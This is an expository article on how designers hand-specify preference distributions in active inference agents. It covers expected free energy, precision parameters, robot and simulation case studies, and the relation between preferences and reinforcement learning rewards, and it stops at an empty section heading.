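# Hand-specified preference distributions in artificial active inference agents

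## What a preference distribution is and how it steers an agent

Active inference is a framework for modelling living or artificial agents. It treats perception, learning and action as ways to make observations fit the agent's probabilistic model. Computational neuroscientists, most prominently Karl Friston of University College London, developed it to model human cognition and behaviour. Engineers have since used it to control simulated agents and robots.

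An active inference agent's goals are encoded as a probability distribution over outcomes, called its preference distribution. Some outcomes get a high prior probability, and the agent picks courses of action that make those outcomes likely. In most simulations and robots, a person chooses these probabilities before the agent takes its first step, so the preferences are called hand-specified. This raises the philosophical question of whether food matters to the agent, or only to the designer, when the designer has specified food as the outcome to reach. The answer depends largely on how the probabilities affect the agent once it is running.

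### The agent's model

An active inference agent has no direct access to the state of its surroundings. It receives observations (a smell, a camera reading, a signal of its own position) and infers from them the hidden states that probably produced them. For this it uses a generative model, a set of probabilities describing how hidden states change and how they produce observations. When states, observations and actions all come from finite lists and time moves in steps, the model takes a form that engineers call a partially observable Markov decision process. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*, describe it with four arrays:

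- A, the likelihood: the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B, the transitions: the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action.
- C, the preferences: prior probabilities for the observations themselves.
- D, the initial beliefs: the probability of each state at the start.

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* gives the example of a subject at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One of the two arms is more likely to give a reward, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. There are eight hidden states (four locations in each of two contexts) and seven observations, so A has seven rows and eight columns. At the junction and the cue, the state determines the observation. In the arms, the observation is probabilistic. If the cue pointed left, the left arm yields the reward with some high probability *p* and nothing with probability 1 − *p*.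 Each of the four moves has its own B. The B for "go left" moves the subject to the left arm from anywhere except the right arm, which the subject cannot leave. C has a high entry for finding the reward and a low one for being in an arm without it.

In this literature, a policy, written π, is a fixed sequence of actions. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action.) The number of policies grows quickly with the length of the plan. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are 256 possible four-step policies.

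When an observation arrives, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the hidden state. A "belief" here is a stored probability distribution, and the word implies nothing about consciousness. Exact Bayesian updating usually costs too much computation, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief Q(s) to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as it can:

$$F = D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}[\ln P(o\mid s)]$$

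$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. F is therefore low when the belief explains the observation well and stays close to what the model predicted beforehand. F is also an upper bound on the surprise of the observation, −ln P(o), so an agent that lowers F lowers this bound. All these quantities are measured in nats because they use natural logarithms.

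### Why a preference is a prior probability

Surprise links prediction to preference. Parr and Friston begin with the fact that an organism continues to exist only while it stays within a limited range of conditions. They give the example of a flightless animal near a cliff, which has to stay on one side of the edge. Anyone who tracked such an animal for long enough would find it on safe ground with high probability and over the edge with almost none. If an agent's model has those same probabilities as its prior over observations, and the agent chooses actions that keep surprise low, it will stay away from the edge. The prior plays the role that a goal plays in other frameworks, and a preferred outcome is formally just an outcome with a high prior probability.

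This is an odd use of "prior", since a hungry animal can be nearly sure of finding no food today and still prefer to find it. The formalism therefore keeps two distributions separate. Q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of what will happen under a given policy, and P*(o) is the preference distribution, which usually stays the same whatever the policy. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the contrast as one between how things are and how they should be for the agent.

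Researchers disagree about whether P* belongs in the generative model. Parr and Friston list C among the model's arrays. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, object that A, B and D already imply a probability for every observation, which need not equal the preferred one. They treat preferences as a separate target distribution. They also prove that if the target and the model share both the likelihood and the inference from observations back to states, the preferred states must have exactly the probabilities that the agent's prior gives them, so the agent can prefer only what it expects. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, likewise attach preferences to the generative model as an extra factor. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, classes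 A, B and D as "belief parameters" and C as "value parameters", but concedes that the division is somewhat artificial. Champion and colleagues seem to have the better argument, and in practice, at least, a designer can change C without changing A, B or D.

Designers usually write preferences as logarithms, one number per outcome, and a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities:

$$P^*(o) = \frac{e^{C(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{C(o')}}$$

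Adding the same constant to every entry of C multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Entries of 2 and 0, of 5 and 3, or of 1 and −1 therefore all give the same distribution. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference* that log preferences are defined only up to an additive constant, so only the differences between outcomes matter. Poschl removes this freedom by shifting the entries so that they average zero. The sign of an entry does not by itself make an outcome good or bad, because an entry has meaning only relative to the others. A difference of 2 means that the preferred outcome is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable under P* as the other.

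### How the agent scores a policy

An agent cannot compute the free energy of observations it has not yet had. It scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and a low score is a good one. For a single future step,

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

and the score of a longer policy is the sum over its steps. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes that the policy is predicted to bring and the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the agent would observe even if it knew which state it was in. A dark room has high ambiguity and a well-lit one has low ambiguity.

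The same quantity has another form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln P^*(o)]}_{\text{preference satisfaction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs about the hidden state. It equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, because uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the state were known provides no information about the state. Risk is minus the preference satisfaction minus that same entropy. Adding risk and ambiguity therefore gives the second form, which is minus the preference satisfaction minus the information gain. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for outsiders, uses this second form, and *EcoNet*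 (2025), a paper on controlling household energy use, gives both.

A policy can score well by leading to preferred outcomes or by giving the agent information, and both contributions are measured in nats. This common unit lets the agent weigh one against the other without a separate bonus for exploration.

Scores become choices through another softmax:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

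The number γ is the precision over policies, and many presentations leave it at 1. *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, for instance, defines policy probabilities as a softmax of −G before an observation and of −G − F after it, where F measures how badly each policy accounts for what the agent has already observed. To choose an action, Torresan and colleagues' agent adds up the probabilities of all policies with the same next action and takes the action with the largest total.

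### Competing definitions of expected free energy

The formulas above are one choice among several, and the alternatives are not all equivalent. Many papers measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, comparing the states that a policy is predicted to reach with a set of preferred states. Torresan and colleagues, Nuijten and colleagues, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) all do this. They also subtract a term for novelty, the information that an action would yield about the model's parameters, such as the entries of A and B. This term is zero for an agent that already knows those parameters.

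Champion and colleagues showed that risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the form with information gain, while risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on it, so the two versions can rank policies differently. The version over states can be derived, but the derivation assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. The version over observations still rests on its intuitive appeal. Nuijten and colleagues strengthen the case for states by adding priors that favour informative plans to ordinary variational free energy, from which they recover the version over states plus a cost for changing beliefs.

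Preferences over observations can also be inconsistent with the likelihood. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its own observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The probability of the first observation therefore can't exceed 0.6, whatever the distribution over states. If a designer gives it a preferred probability of 0.8, no distribution over states can produce that target, and solving for one gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. An agent with such preferences still runs normally, but problems arise when someone tries to combine preferences over states and over observations in one agent, or to translate between them.

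From here on, expected free energy means risk over observations plus ambiguity. This is the version for which both forms given above hold exactly, and it matches the practice of defining C over outcomes. When every observation identifies its state with certainty, the versions are equal except for any novelty term.

### A worked example

Take an agent with two possible outcomes, food and no food, and two policies. Policy one yields food with probability 0.9 and policy two with probability 0.2. The designer writes log preferences of 2 for food and 0 for no food, so P*(food) = $e^2/(e^2+1)$ = 0.88 and P*(no food) = 0.12. γ is 1, and ambiguity is zero because the agent can tell without error whether food is present.

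Setting ambiguity to zero is a real simplification. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), minimising ambiguity is already enough to draw a simulated agent towards food locations, since those are the places where it can best resolve its uncertainty about the environment. An agent like that would look as if it preferred food whatever its C contained. With ambiguity at zero, differences in G come from risk alone:

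- Policy one: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.12) ≈ 0.002 nats
- Policy two: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.88) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.12) ≈ 1.23 nats

The totals use unrounded preferences. The softmax gives policy one a probability of 0.77. Swapping the two entries of C gives "no food" a value of 2 and "food" a value of 0.

| | Policy one (food 0.9) | Policy two (food 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, food preferred | 0.002 | 1.23 |
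| Probability of choosing it | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Risk, no food preferred | 1.60 | 0.03 |
| Probability of choosing it | 0.17 | 0.83 |

With the two preference values swapped, the agent now avoids food, giving policy two a probability of 0.83. Its likelihood, transitions, initial beliefs and predictions of each policy's outcomes are unchanged.

The other form of G subtracts information gain from the negative expected log preference and gives the same scores. With food preferred, policy one has a negative expected log preference of 0.327 nats and an information gain of 0.325, so its G is 0.002. For policy two the values are 1.727 and 0.500, so its G is 1.23. Policy two's outcome is less predictable, so the agent would learn more from it, but not nearly enough to make up for the missing food.

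A further policy that delivered food with certainty would score 0.127, which is worse than policy one. Risk measures how closely a policy's outcomes match the preference distribution, which puts food at 0.88, and a 0.9 chance of food is a closer match than certainty. An agent that maximised a reward for food would rank the two policies the other way. If the designer widens the gap in C from 2 to 4, P*(food) rises to 0.98 and the certain policy scores better, at 0.02 against 0.09 for policy one. The agent's ranking of policies therefore depends on the size of the numbers in C as well as their order.

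### What precision does

Precision is the confidence attached to a belief or a preference. For a bell-shaped belief, it is the inverse of the variance, and it determines how much weight the belief gets relative to others. Active inference uses several precisions, which act in different places.

Policy precision, γ, sets how strongly the agent favors better-scoring policies, without changing their ranking. In the food example with food preferred, policy one has a probability of 0.77 when γ is 1, 0.92 when γ is 2, and 0.99 when γ is 4. When γ is 0, the agent picks at random. In many implementations, γ has its own prior and the agent updates it over time, as Sajid and colleagues describe.

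Multiplying every entry of C by a constant has a similar effect on behaviour to multiplying γ, but it also changes the target distribution. Doubling the entries to 4 and 0 gives policy one a probability of 0.93, close to the result of doubling γ. Doubling γ leaves P*(food) at 0.88, so a sure supply of food would still score worse than policy one.

The likelihood has a precision too. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* explains that when this precision is infinite, the hidden state fully determines the observation, and when it is zero, observations are random whatever the state. The food agent's likelihood has infinite precision because its observations are unambiguous. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the same trade-off in perception, where precise sensory data pull a belief strongly towards themselves and a precise prior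 resists the pull. Predictive coding is a related theory that models the brain as a hierarchy that uses prediction errors to correct its predictions.

### Three meanings of "salience"

Discussions of whether things matter to an agent often use the word "salience", which has at least three meanings in the related literatures.

Parr and Friston define salience as expected information gain, so the most salient place in a visual scene is the one where a glance would most reduce uncertainty about what the scene contains. *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on the enjoyment of video games, uses the same definition. By this definition, policy two is the food agent's more salient option, with an expected information gain of 0.500 nats against 0.325 for the other, although the agent usually avoids it.

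Work on psychosis often connects salience with precision weighting. Patients with "aberrant salience" find significance in events that other people would ignore, and Sterzer and colleagues trace this to the brain giving too much weight to its prediction errors. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia* treats aberrant salience as a disrupted precision mechanism. Parr and Friston call this weighting attention, since it concerns how reliable a signal is, and use salience for what an action would reveal. *A World Unto Itself*, a paper on human communication, notes that "attention" covers both in everyday use.

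In the remaining sense, something is salient to an agent when it matters to that agent as good, bad or worth attending to. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* quotes the psychiatrist Shitij Kapur, who made aberrant salience a central idea in the study of psychosis, as placing it at the level of reward and "motivational significance". The same paper questions whether everything called salience involves a single process. *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience* also concerns salience in the sense of mattering, since its topic is events that become meaningful to the person who experiences them.

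From here on, "salience" has only this last meaning, and information gain and precision are called by name. Neither is the same as mattering, since a glance can be highly informative about something unimportant, and a very reliable signal can be about something nobody cares about. C comes closer because its entries determine which outcomes the agent works towards. But somebody typed in the 2 and the 0 in the food agent's C, and it is disputed whether such an entry is enough to make food matter to the agent itself.

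## How designers write preferences into simulated agents and robots

The food agent has two possible outcomes, so its designer had only two numbers to choose. A robot with a camera has too many possible observations to list, and a robot arm moves through a continuous range of joint angles. Depending on the agent, designers therefore attach preferences to observations, hidden states, a reward signal, a final state the agent should reach, or a target position for a joint. This choice affects who picks the numbers and what they base them on.

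### Observations, hidden states and rewards

In the simplest method, used in the food example, the designer lists the outcomes and gives each a log preference. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Computation* in 2025) uses this method for an agent in a maze of black and white squares. The agent observes only the colour of the square it is on. The researchers wanted it to avoid black squares, which they compare to a foot shock, and they tried two strengths of preference. A difference of 1 in log preference makes white about 2.7 times as probable as black under the preference distribution, and a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. On its way to a target, the agent with the weaker preference took a short cut across a black square, while the agent with the stronger one took a path of about 20 steps that stayed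 on white. The maze doesn't determine either number, and the researchers seem to have picked them to produce two kinds of behaviour.

When observations are images, listing a preference for every possible outcome is impractical. Engineers instead specify one preferred image and give other images less probability the further they are from it, usually following a bell curve. Whoever sets the task supplies the image, and engineers tend to find the width of the curve by trial and error.

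Designers can write preferences over hidden states by hand only if they know what the states stand for. In a grid world each state is a tile, so the designer marks the tile to reach. The hidden states that a neural network learns have no labels. Engineers can solve this by giving the network a picture of the goal and using the state it infers as the preferred state.

Many larger simulations use existing reinforcement learning environments, which already send the agent a numerical reward. As Torresan and colleagues describe, researchers often treat this reward as one more observation and give high rewards a high preferred probability. The preferences then come from the benchmark's designer, as do any intermediate goals, since some designers reward the agent at every step and others only once, at the end.

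### Intended goal states

A preference over outcomes applies all along the agent's path. Friston and colleagues add a second kind of prior, written h, which covers only where the path should end. They call the states it picks out "intended states", and the agent plans backwards from them in a procedure they call inductive planning:

1. Start from the intended state.
2. Find every state from which some action can lead there, ignoring transitions whose probability is below a small threshold.
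3. Repeat this from the states just found, one step further back each time, until the agent's current state appears.
4. Look at the states found one round earlier. These are the ones from which the goal is still within reach in time, so add a large cost, H, to any policy that leads elsewhere on the next move.

The probability of a policy is then a softmax of −G − H. The backward search only checks whether one state connects to another, so it takes very little computation even over long distances.

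One test of the method compared two agents on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with four coloured balls on three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Both agents looked only one move ahead. The first had ordinary preferences over outcomes, which made arrangements resembling the target somewhat attractive, and it failed on problems that needed five or more moves. The second had the target arrangement as an intended state and solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight moves or more.

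Their other test is a simulated game of Pong, modelled on an earlier experiment in which neurons in a dish moved a paddle. The first agent had no intended states. When it missed the ball, the simulation sent random input to all its sensory channels. This made observations after a miss unpredictable, and the agent avoided those states because they were ambiguous. It achieved rallies of up to seven hits on a small board, but only up to four on a wider one. The researchers then gave a second agent intended states, those in which the paddle meets the ball. On the wider board, this agent managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

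Friston and colleagues compare this step to telling a child what someone expects of her. They note that researchers usually hard-code the outcome preferences, the initial beliefs and h, although an agent can learn them. In Pong, the researchers chose those states because of the rules of the game, which the agent's model doesn't contain. The first agent's good play also depended on a human choice, the decision to follow each miss with noise.

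### Set points in continuous control

A controller for a robot arm has to issue motor commands many times a second, and the possible movements form no finite list of policies. In this setting, designers usually put the goal into the model of how the arm moves. Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato (2019), in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference*, did this for a real arm with seven joints. Instead of the arm's true physics, they wrote

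$$f(\mu) = \mu_d - \mu$$

where μ is the current estimate of the joint angles, $\mu_d$ is the desired angles, and f is the predicted rate of change. The model thus predicts that the joints are always on their way to the target, moving fast when far away and slowly when close. Free energy becomes a sum of squared errors, each weighted by a precision. Some of the errors compare the sensors with the estimate, and others compare the estimated motion with f.

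The robot reduces this sum by shifting its estimate and by using its motors to change what the sensors read. Suppose a joint is at 0 radians, the target is 1, and the sensor and the prior have equal precision. Leaving velocities aside, the estimate that minimises free energy is 0.5. The motors then turn the joint to bring the sensor reading closer to 0.5, which moves the estimate further towards 1. This continues until the reading, the estimate and the target agree.

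The controller's design biases its state estimate during the movement. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) traces this bias to the desired state in the prior and proposes a controller without the bias.

Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning*, showed that active inference controllers are directly related to PID control, a standard industrial method that bases its correction on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. An operator enters the set point of a PID controller, and the arm's target state $\mu_d$ plays the same role here. Body temperature also has a set point, but an organism has to stay near it to survive, while the arm's existence doesn't depend on reaching $\mu_d$.

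*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) uses set points at a larger scale, in a simulated Fetch robot with a wheeled base and a seven-joint arm. The term κ(μ* − μ) pulls the estimated position μ toward the desired state μ* with strength κ, and a similar term pushes it away from obstacles. A higher-level model selects among five skills, such as picking up an object or fetching it from a drawer. Each skill is a fixed series of goals. To pick something up, the robot unfolds its arm, moves above the object, grasps it, backs away and folds the arm again.

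The team tested the robot on three household tasks from the Habitat benchmark. It completed 66.5% overall, against 54.7% for the best reinforcement learning method in the comparison. That method had trained for 100 million steps per skill, while the team tuned each active inference skill by hand over a handful of episodes. The team also gave the robot information it would lack in a real home, such as the floor map.

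### A robot arm with a picture as its goal

Fujii and Murata's *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) uses a physical arm at Keio University. The arm has six degrees of freedom, including the gripper, and a camera faces it across a work area with a dish, a pot and a pan. The area may also contain a blue ball, a red ball or both, and a lid can hide what is in the pot.

People first operated the arm by remote control to record demonstrations of eight kinds of movement, such as carrying a ball from the dish to the pan. Neural networks learned from these recordings to predict future camera images and to compress movements into 64 "abstract actions", each lasting about ten seconds. To act, the system predicts what the camera would show after each of the 64, scores the predictions and carries out the action with the lowest score:

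$$G \approx -\,\text{information gain} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(o - o_{\text{pref}})^2\big]$$

The goal is the image $o_{\text{pref}}$, a picture of the scene as it should look afterwards. λ is the precision of the preference, here one over twice the variance of the bell curve around that image. (It is separate from the policy precision γ, which acts on the finished scores.)

Given a different goal picture, the same trained networks produce a different movement. Fujii and Murata ran 164 trials with goals such as moving a particular ball or opening the lid, and the arm succeeded in 70.7% of them. A diffusion policy, a common method for imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 24.4% with the same kind of goal. The arm closed the lid in every trial of that task and moved the red ball correctly in 61.4% of trials. Most failures came from wrong predictions. For example, the arm sometimes grasped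 nothing but still made the movement of putting the ball down in the right place.

Changing λ had an equally visible effect. In one scene the blue ball was in the pan and the pot's lid was closed, so the camera couldn't show whether the red ball was inside. The researchers compared two abstract actions. One moved the blue ball to the dish, as the goal required, and the other opened the lid.

| Precision λ | Score for moving the ball | Score for opening the lid | What the arm did |
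|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Moved the ball |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Opened the lid |

Moving the ball leaves a squared error of about 421 from the goal picture and gains about 4.7 nats of information. Opening the lid leaves an error of about 1,450 and gains about 6.3 nats. The two actions therefore score equally when λ is roughly 0.0015. The arm pursues the goal above that value and looks under the lid below it.

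Preferences and information are both measured in nats, but someone still has to choose λ, which sets how many nats a given error in the picture is worth. Fujii and Murata say that the switch relies on a hand-tuned number. They didn't test whether looking under the lid helped the arm with any later task.

### A mobile robot that has to find out where it is

In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues, also from Keio, used a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, in a room of about 4.7 by 6.3 metres. Black desk chairs lined three of the walls, so views from different spots often looked alike, and the robot might not be able to work out its position from a single image.

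The researchers drove the robot round the room by hand for 30,000 time steps without aiming for any goal. They trained two networks on the recordings. One proposes eight possible movements at a time, and the other predicts what the camera would see during each. The score of a proposal is

$$G \approx -\,\text{information gain} + \lambda_n \cdot \text{distance}\big(f(\hat{o}), f(o_g)\big)$$

where $\hat{o}$ is a predicted image and $o_g$ is a photograph taken at the destination. A third network, f, turns images into lists of features, and the researchers trained it so that distance between features reflects distance in the room. The robot carries out the first half of the best proposal and then plans again.

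Here the precision rises during the journey. At the nth decision it is

$$\lambda_n = 0.08 + \frac{2.92}{1 + e^{-0.6(n-10)}}$$

which gives about 0.09 at the first decision, 1.54 at the tenth and almost 3 by the twentieth. Early on, information gain dominates and the robot looks around. Later the photograph matters more. In one trial the robot began facing a black chair and turned on the spot, which brought more of the room into view. Near the destination, when a green stool from the goal photograph appeared, it turned towards the stool.

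The main experiment ran each combination of six starting positions and three goal photographs twice. The robot reached its destination in 75% of the 36 trials, compared with 53% for a goal-only version without the information-gain term. The term helped only from starts where the robot couldn't determine its location, raising the success rate from 28% to 78%. From the other starts, the rate was 72% with the term and 78% without it, a difference of one trial.

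The robot uses the photograph only when planning, so anyone can give it a new destination without retraining. With random starting points and random goals from the recorded images, it succeeded in 69.4% of 36 trials. Success fell to 37.5% of 16 trials when the researchers added stools to the room and, in some trials, put stools of unfamiliar colours in the starting or goal view. A new photograph therefore works as a goal mainly when it resembles the images the networks were trained on.

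Yokozawa and colleagues describe the schedule for λ as a heuristic and list it among the system's limitations. Its shape reflects the engineers' assumption that a robot is lost at the start of a journey and later works out where it is. If a robot became lost halfway through, the schedule would give it a value of λ unsuited to its situation.

### Hard, soft and intermediate goals

The robot studies show that a preference's strength matters, but they change it along with many other things. Torresan and colleagues isolated a preference's shape in a 3 by 3 grid, where an agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right. Each episode has five time steps, so the agent can make four moves. It can see which tile it is on but has to learn what its four actions do. It considers all 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reach the goal by going down twice and right twice in some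 order.

The preferences are over tiles and vary in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from that tile. Agents with intermediate goals have a different preference for each time step, together marking out one route to the corner, while agents without them have the same preference at every step. The researchers ran 10 agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

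| | With intermediate goals | Without intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All 10 agents succeed in every episode from the 8th on | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% succeed in most episodes |
| Soft | Slower to learn, with several lapses even after the 17th episode | Same pattern, with a deeper drop |

Without intermediate goals, soft-goal agents did slightly better than hard-goal agents, spending 15% of the time on the goal tile compared with 14.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. If so, the maximum is 20%, because the shortest route reaches the goal only on the last of the five steps, and the agents succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With 10 agents of each kind, a gap that small is weak evidence for soft goals.

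Agents with intermediate goals were more successful than agents without them but learned less about the grid. They settled on one successful sequence of moves and repeated it, so they had little chance to learn what their actions did elsewhere. Agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they didn't test this. The designer also has to know a route in advance to write intermediate goals. That is easy on nine tiles, but in a larger environment, finding a route may be the problem the agent is meant to solve.

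### Why a peaked preference can favour untried policies

Agents without intermediate goals often gave failing sequences of moves a higher probability than successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to how uncertainty affects risk. When an agent has rarely tried a sequence, its predicted outcome is spread over many tiles, which is closer to a peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile is.

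Four states are enough to show the effect. Suppose the designer gives the goal a preferred probability of 0.97 and each of the other three states 0.01. If the agent has no idea where a policy leads, it predicts each state with probability 0.25, and the risk is

$$0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.97} + 3 \times 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.01} \approx 2.08 \text{ nats}$$

If the agent is certain it will end up in a wrong state, the risk is ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats. For comparison, the table includes a soft preference that falls by a factor of *e* with each step from the goal, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

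| What the agent predicts | Risk with the hard preference | Risk with the soft preference |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, for certain | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| All four states equally | 2.08 | 0.55 |
| A wrong state, for certain | 4.61 | 1.44 to 3.44 |

Over a single step, the agent still favors a policy that is certain to reach the goal, but it may not over a longer route. If the four states are in a row, with the agent at one end and the goal at the other, the direct route passes through two wrong states. With the hard preference, its total risk is 4.61 + 4.61 + 0.03, or about 9.24. An untried policy that predicts all four states equally at every step has a total risk of about 6.23. On risk alone, the agent would consider the untried policy about 20 times as probable as the route it knows will work.

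Softening the preference lowers the totals to 4.32 for the known route and 1.66 for the untried one, which is still about 14 times as probable. Torresan and colleagues call soft goals an effective way to limit the problem. The improvement in this example is modest, consistent with the small difference between their soft-goal and hard-goal agents. Intermediate goals remove the problem altogether. If the hard preference moves along the row with the agent, the total risk is about 0.09 for the known route and 6.23 for the untried one.

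Two other parts of the calculation kept the agents in the experiment from failing completely. Untried sequences account poorly for what the agent observes, which lowers their probability. The agents also pool the probabilities of sequences that share a next action, so the six good sequences could outweigh a single bad one. The error also partly corrects itself, because an agent that follows an untried sequence learns where it goes. Torresan and colleagues regard this as an extra push to explore, in addition to the expected free energy terms that encourage exploration.

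A very strong preference for the corner tile can make one of these agents wander off, which an observer might mistake for a weak preference. Inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior is therefore risky, even when a designer has written them down explicitly.

### Relevance outside the preference distribution

A preference distribution ranks only the possibilities that the rest of the model provides, and designers usually supply those too.

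Designers define an agent's state space before its preferences. In the high-level model that Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues wrote for the Fetch robot, the robot can be at the pick-up location, at the drop-off location or somewhere else, and they describe this third state as irrelevant to the task. It covers the kitchen, the hallway and the rest of the home, so the high-level model cannot be given a preference for the hallway over the kitchen. A lower-level model tracks walls and furniture, but as obstacles. Friston and colleagues' Pong agent starts without knowing what its states look like, but the researchers fixed the number of states at 40 and the order in which they follow one another.

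The outcome categories that designers choose also shape what an agent can prefer. The maze agent can have preferences only about colour, such as white over black, because its designers gave it no other sensor. When the outcomes are images, which differences count depends on how the system compares them. Fujii and Murata's arm compares a predicted picture directly with the goal picture. If the goal photograph shows the blue ball in the pan and the red ball on the dish, moving the red ball counts against an action, even if the person who took the photograph didn't care where that ball was. The TurtleBot's network f emphasises differences related to position, so its goal photograph mainly specifies a place.

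The list of policies may matter as much as the preferences. Fujii and Murata's arm chooses among 64 actions that it distilled from eight kinds of human demonstration, and Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues' robot chooses among five skills. To measure how much such a list contributes, Yokozawa and colleagues kept the goal photographs and the scoring rule but replaced the network that proposes movements with a simpler one that draws them from a bell curve. The success rate fell from 75% to 36.1%. A third method, which searched for good movements from scratch, failed in all nine of its trials, even though the robot could tell where it was at the start of each. The original network had been trained on a person's driving, so part of the robot's seemingly goal-directed behaviour comes from how that person drove round the room.

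Designers set nearly all of the precisions described so far by hand, including the arm's λ, the TurtleBot's schedule, and the four variances in the 2019 arm controller. The variances control how far the target pulls the estimate away from the sensor readings. If the prior in the one-joint example had three times the sensor's precision, the first estimate would be 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the joint would make a larger initial correction toward the same target.

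A designer can also leave the preferences themselves to somebody else. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulated arms with three to six links, surrounded by four round objects. Two of the objects are targets, and the arm succeeds when it touches both at once. Only a simulated user knows which two they are. The system previews a movement, the user answers with a yes or a no, and the system updates the probability $p_k$ that object k is a target. The log preference is

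$$\ln P_C = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k\,(1-\phi_k)^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\phi_k$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the arm covers object k. As $p_k$ rises from 0.5 to 1, leaving that object uncovered becomes twice as costly. The user's answers therefore change the preference while the arm is working, and nobody has to type in a weight for any object.

The method works, though less well than giving the arm the correct targets. The test conditions were also favourable, because the simulated user answered according to the same model that the system used to interpret the answers. The answers could only distinguish between six possibilities, the six ways of picking two objects out of four. The researchers had already decided that these objects were the things worth touching, that exactly two of them counted, and that touching the others carried no penalty, so a user would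 have no way to tell the arm to avoid one of them. They also switched off information gain in the part of the system that moves the arm, so the arm never moves just to find something out.

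## Preferences compared with reward functions in reinforcement learning

A designer who uses reinforcement learning also has to specify what the agent should pursue. Designers usually do this with a reward function, which assigns a number to states or actions, and the agent learns to maximize the sum of those numbers. One line of algebra converts a reward function into a preference distribution or back again, but researchers disagree about how much the conversion changes.

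### Translating one into the other

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, 0 for an ordinary step and −1 for falling into a hole. The designer multiplies each reward by a positive number β and puts the results through the softmax already used for log preferences:

$$P^*(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta R(o')}}$$

With β at 4, the log preferences are 4, 0 and −4, and the preferred probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. To convert preferences back into rewards, the designer divides each log preference by β. Rewards obtained from probabilities this way are never positive, but when an agent compares plans of equal length, only the differences between rewards matter, as with log preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) use this conversion in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* and point out that it also covers rewards that depend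 on the last action, if the designer redefines the state to include the previous state and action.

The number β has no counterpart in the reward function. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, a reward maximiser ranks its plans as before, but the softmax with the same β gives a much more peaked preference distribution. A reward function therefore determines a preference distribution only after someone has chosen β, the number of nats per unit of reward. The engineers at Keio had to make the same choice when they set λ for their robot arm.

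### Matching a distribution and maximising a reward

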